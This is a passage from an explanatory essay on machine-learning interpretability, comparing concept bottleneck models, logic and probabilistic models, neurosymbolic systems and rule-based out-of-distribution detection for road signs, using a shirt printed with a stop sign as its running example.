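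About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone. The people who used the controls may simply have been more careful, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the gain, because excluding non-users made no comparable difference for emails. In both studies, people who used the controls also rated the model slightly less competent on one question, perhaps because they had seen more of its mistakes.

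Neither study tested out-of-distribution objects. The emails and photographs came from the models' ordinary test data, and every item belonged to one of the two classes. For the birds, the researchers also chose pictures that clearly showed all six concepts, and checked the true values by hand.

The printed shirt would be a harder test because the model's four concept predictions are all correct. Red, octagon and STOP are present, and the post is absent. Someone who checked them against the picture would change nothing, and the model would still answer "stop sign" with 73% confidence. To catch the error, the person would have to know that a stop sign on a chest is not a real traffic sign and overrule the label.

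## Whether a model written as logic or probabilities would be easier to diagnose

A concept bottleneck model has one readable step between two learned parts. Some researchers would go further and write the whole model as logical rules, or as probabilities attached to named things. John Wentworth argued in a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, that this would help much less than people expect.

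Wentworth's example is a small diagram of causes in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. Probabilities describe how strongly each cause influences its effect. If such a model wrongly predicts a dry pavement, it seems easy to check each step and find the faulty one.

### Tracing an error through named parts

The case for explicit models is strongest when they are small. Suppose a car uses three features to tell real stop signs from shirts. Every real sign has all three, and the car passes ten shirts for every sign. Bayes' rule starts from those odds and multiplies them by how much more common each feature is on signs than on shirts.

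| Evidence | Share of shirts with it | Odds, real sign to shirt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | | 1 to 10 |
| Red | 1 in 10 | 1 to 1 |
| Octagonal outline | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 |
| The word STOP | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 to 1 |

The model gives far too high a probability that a shirt with a printed stop sign is a real sign, and an engineer can see why. It multiplies the probabilities for the colour, the outline and the word as if they were independent, but a printed stop sign has all three at once. If one shirt in 10,000 has the full print, the odds in favour of a real sign should be 1,000 to 1. Those odds are still wrong for the shirt, so the model needs another variable for whether the sign appears to be on someone's chest. If that is true of every shirt but only one real sign in 100,000, the odds fall to 1 to 100. An engineer could not make these repairs so directly in a network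 with millions of unnamed weights.

In *All of Alex Khripin's Comments + Replies*, Khripin argued that interpretability matters mainly for working out why a system might be wrong, before or after it fails. A hand-coded tree detector that looks for green pixels won't work in a deciduous forest in autumn, and anyone who reads the code can predict this. Khripin added that named variables in traditional systems usually have a known source. "Season" may come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. A trained network might usefully learn to overrule a broken sensor, but it would be hard to predict when it would do so.

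### Whether the name fits the thing

Wentworth objects that readers understand such a model mostly through its variable names, which don't affect what it computes. Replacing "sprinkler" and "rain" with random strings would leave the results unchanged, and the same diagram could describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep. Interpreting a model means connecting its internal quantities to things in the world, and labelling one of them "tree" doesn't establish that it tracks trees. Wentworth sees an advantage in unlabelled networks, because it is obvious that nobody knows what their parts mean.

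In the shirt example, a neural network would in practice have to detect from the pixels whether an object is on a person's chest, and the engineer would have to trust its output.

Wentworth replied to Khripin that the green-pixel detector is not interpretable, since interpreting it as a tree detector is a mistake. Khripin answered that every system has limits, and that a tree detector that works only in daylight is perfectly usable. They disagree partly about what "interpretable" means. Khripin's usage seems more helpful for diagnosis, because an engineer who knows that "tree" means green pixels has already found the fault. But the engineer knows this only because a person wrote the rule. If a trained network supplied the "tree" variable, the engineer could not detect the same fault from the variable's name.

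Other commenters thought Wentworth's title was too strong. One later reviewer pointed out that a model with five parameters is obviously easier to understand than one with 5,000, but that models with a trillion or a quadrillion parameters are both hopeless to understand. Nathan Helm-Burger imagined turning a large network into a diagram with a billion nodes, each accurately described in a few paragraphs. He thought this would be easier to interpret, but not by enough to trust it with critical decisions. A stop-sign model needs perhaps a dozen variables, so its size is less of a concern than whether the variables' names fit.

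### Right answers from wrong symbols

Later research makes Wentworth's objection precise. Neurosymbolic systems use neural networks to turn pixels into named symbols, then apply explicit rules to the symbols. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) review what happens when training checks only the final answer. Their main example is a car whose rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The network can learn to label both as "red light", because the car correctly stops either way.

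*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes what could happen if engineers reused these symbols in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency.

| Scene | "Red light" | "Pedestrian" | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red light only | On | Off | Stops, correctly | Drives on, correctly |
| Pedestrian only | On | Off | Stops, correctly | Drives on, wrongly |
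| Neither | Off | Off | Drives on, correctly | Drives on, correctly |

The car makes no driving mistakes, so a test of its driving wouldn't reveal that its stated reason for stopping is false whenever it stops for a pedestrian. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler case. If a network must read three handwritten digits so that the first two add up to the third, and it gets no other feedback, it can satisfy the rule by calling every digit 0.

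Marconato and colleagues agree that labelled examples of pedestrians and red lights help prevent this, but such labels are usually missing, and finding a cheap substitute is an open problem. Marra and colleagues consider explicit rules worth having because people can trace which symbols produced an answer and correct them, though the trace doesn't explain how the network arrived at those symbols.

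### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people shouldn't rely on explanations of unreadable models when the stakes are high. A separate explanation can't match the original model everywhere, she says, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and an engineer looking for an error has to troubleshoot both the explanation and the model. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps explaining "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly identical. Bad explanations can also be hard to recognise. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations of models that use tables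 of data, and found that some widely used quality measures rated the damaged versions higher than the intact ones.

Rudin argues that the usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate, is a myth, especially for tables of data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results exposed problems in the data, and fixing these brought significant improvements. Rudin also argues that if a large and varied set of models fits the data about equally well, the set probably includes one that people can read. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the view that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and readability.

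Rudin acknowledges that interpretability is harder to define for images, since a single pixel means little. Rudin's example of a solution is the prototype network that matches parts of birds. But the car-part experiment showed that the matches in such a network may not mean what they appear to mean.

Readable models can also make people worse at spotting errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula. When an apartment had more bathrooms than bedrooms and the model priced it far too high, people who saw the formula were less likely to correct the price.

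Too much information seems to have caused the difference, which essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments. In another experiment, people estimated the price themselves before seeing the model, and those shown the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, so the results may not apply to engineers debugging a classifier. The results do suggest that a readable model works better alongside something that flags unfamiliar inputs.

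### Krueger's car and elephant

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, makes a related argument against mechanistic interpretability in *Cars and Elephants* (2022). Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. Krueger imagines someone who wants safe transport and has a broken-down car and a healthy elephant, which represents a trained network. They could repair the car, or study the elephant until they could make its behaviour predictable.

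Krueger argues that if people can build AI systems that are both powerful and understandable, simple principles must underlie what those systems do. He sees no reason to expect that extracting these principles from a trained network would be easier than building with them from the start. He calls the argument "handwavy" and doubts that people could fully understand very advanced systems.

Commenters mostly criticised the analogy. Wentworth said that nobody has a car, only something like the Flintstones' car, which moves because of the legs hidden underneath. In other words, people's understanding of the labels makes the system appear to work. LawrenceC pointed out that the elephant does work, and that nobody knew how to build an understandable system with the abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that inspection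 can be useful without explaining everything. An engineer can learn that red alone raises the score for "stop sign" without understanding the other features.

Koen Holtman's view was closer to Krueger's. Software engineers who need provable safety don't start with tangled code that happens to pass its tests, and Holtman thinks a trained network is much like that code.

Krueger and Wentworth ended up with fairly similar views. Wentworth favours having networks supply symbols to a readable layer of logic, provided someone checks what the symbols mean. Krueger thinks that testing, or a better theory of training, might provide that check without taking the network apart. In the follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, he suggests working from both ends. A commenter objected that a large program can have many unforeseen bugs even if it is well labelled. Krueger answered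 that reverse engineering faces the same obstacle, since people would have to understand an equally complicated explanation.

The value of inspection was still disputed. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) note in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that Google DeepMind gave such work lower priority in March 2025, a month before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more of it.

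### Rules for German road signs

Konstantin Kirchheim and Frank Ortmeier built a hybrid of the kind Krueger and Wentworth discussed. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, they trained three separate networks on German road signs. One network names the type of sign, another its colour, and the third its shape. The system then checks 43 rules, one for each type of sign. The rule for stop signs is

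$$\text{class}(x)=\text{stop sign} \;\rightarrow\; \text{colour}(x)=\text{red} \,\wedge\, \text{shape}(x)=\text{octagon}$$

The arrow means "if, then", and $\wedge$ means "and". A picture breaks this rule only if the class network labels it a stop sign and another network's output doesn't match the colour or shape the rule requires. A picture labelled as a yield sign satisfies the rule whatever the other networks output.

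Each rule $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which the system learns from familiar signs. A Markov logic network uses the weights to assign a probability to each combination $z$ of class, colour and shape:

$$P(z)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(z)\Big)$$

Here $\varphi_i(z)$ is 1 if the combination satisfies rule $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $Z$ is the same for every picture, Kirchheim and Ortmeier leave it out and use a simpler OOD score:

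$$D(x)=-\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(x)$$

A higher score means a stranger picture, and breaking a rule with a positive weight raises the score by that weight. In one example, the networks labelled an unfamiliar picture a stop sign but didn't find an octagon. This broke the rule that a stop sign should be octagonal, which raised the score by about 4.89. Since $e^{4.89}$ is about 133, under the model this combination is 133 times less probable than one that satisfies the rule and is otherwise equal. The system can also give the broken rule as a reason, whereas confidence and distance scores supply only a number.

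The system can combine the rules with an ordinary OOD detector by multiplying the rule score by $p(x)$, the share of familiar pictures that the detector rates at least as strange as the picture $x$. Since the rule score is normally negative, a small $p(x)$ raises the result towards zero, which marks the picture as stranger.

The table shows the results on German signs. An ensemble pools the outputs of several networks.

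| Method | AUROC | Familiar signs rejected when the system catches 95% of unfamiliar pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules alone | 0.862 | 93.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.992 | 1.85% |
| Mahalanobis distance with rules | 0.997 | 1.20% |
| Ensemble | 0.998 | 0.86% |
| Ensemble with rules | 0.999 | 0.54% |

The rules are a poor detector on their own. If nearly all familiar signs satisfy every rule, an AUROC of 0.862 implies that about 28% of the unfamiliar pictures also do, because AUROC counts a tie between a familiar and an unfamiliar picture as half. Catching 95% of the unfamiliar pictures would then require rejecting nearly every picture, including the familiar signs.

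Adding the rules to the ensemble cut its false alarms by 37%, but the test was easy. The unfamiliar pictures included rooms, landscapes, wildlife and random noise, none of which looks much like a road sign. Weighting the rules made little difference here, since an earlier version with strict, unweighted rules had almost the same AUROC.

### When the colour or shape is wrong

An invented example shows how an error in one network affects the result. It has only three types of sign, whose rules have weights of 5, 4 and 3. A sign that satisfies all three rules has a rule score of −12, and one that breaks only the stop-sign rule has a rule score of −7. If familiar signs satisfy all the rules, a threshold of −0.6 lets 95% of them pass. In the cases below, the class network labels every object a stop sign, and the colour network labels every object red.

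| Object | Shape network's label | Rule score | $p(x)$ | Combined score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean stop sign | Octagon | −12 | 0.50 | −6.00 | Accepted |
| Plain red shirt | Circle | −7 | 0.06 | −0.42 | Rejected |
| Plain red shirt, shape misread | Octagon | −12 | 0.06 | −0.72 | Accepted |
| Snowy stop sign, shape misread | Triangle | −7 | 0.08 | −0.56 | Rejected |
| Shirt with a printed stop sign | Octagon | −12 | 0.40 | −4.80 | Accepted |

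The system wrongly rejects the snowy sign, and its stated reason is false, because the sign is an octagon. But the reason directs an engineer to the shape network, where the fault lies. When the shape network mistakes the plain shirt for an octagon, the system accepts the shirt and gives no reason to investigate.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested what happens when the networks tend to make the same mistakes by giving all three the same features, with a separate final layer for each. The AUROC of the rules alone fell from 0.862 to 0.536, close to guessing, and adding them to the ensemble now made it slightly worse. A picture with features like those of a stop sign probably got the labels "stop sign", "red" and "octagon" together.

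This result suggests that the original rules worked largely because the three networks made different mistakes about strange pictures. If so, some of the stated reasons for rejecting pictures were misleading. For example, the system might reject a photograph of a bedroom because it had the wrong shape for a stop sign, when the shape network's output was arbitrary.

The training labels make this more likely. Kirchheim and Ortmeier derived each sign's colour and shape from its type instead of labelling them by hand. But the stop sign is the only octagon among the 43 German signs, so "octagon" and "stop sign" apply to the same training pictures. The shape network could learn to detect the word STOP and never learn the outline. Wentworth's objection therefore applies to this working system. An engineer could test for the problem with blank octagons and with the word STOP on a square board.

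Even a rule written in plain words can mislead. Kirchheim and Ortmeier also had a computer search 702 candidate rules for photographs of celebrities, and one of the five it kept was that people wearing lipstick have grey hair. A rule can have a negative weight, so that breaking it makes a picture seem more familiar. That may be why such an odd rule was useful, but a reader would have to check its weight to know.

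### When a printed sign satisfies every rule

Kirchheim and Ortmeier didn't test printed signs, but a good print on a shirt should pass even if all three networks work perfectly, because it is red and octagonal and no rule mentions what it is on. An engineer can predict this failure by reading the rules, much as Khripin's reader could predict that the green-pixel detector would fail in autumn. This is a clear advantage over an ordinary network, where someone would have to think of testing a shirt to discover the failure.

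Adding a rule that stop signs don't appear on clothing is easy, but the rule would need a fourth network to recognise clothing, and most of the problem would move into that network, as with the concept "held in a hand". The German pictures couldn't train it because they show little beyond the sign itself.
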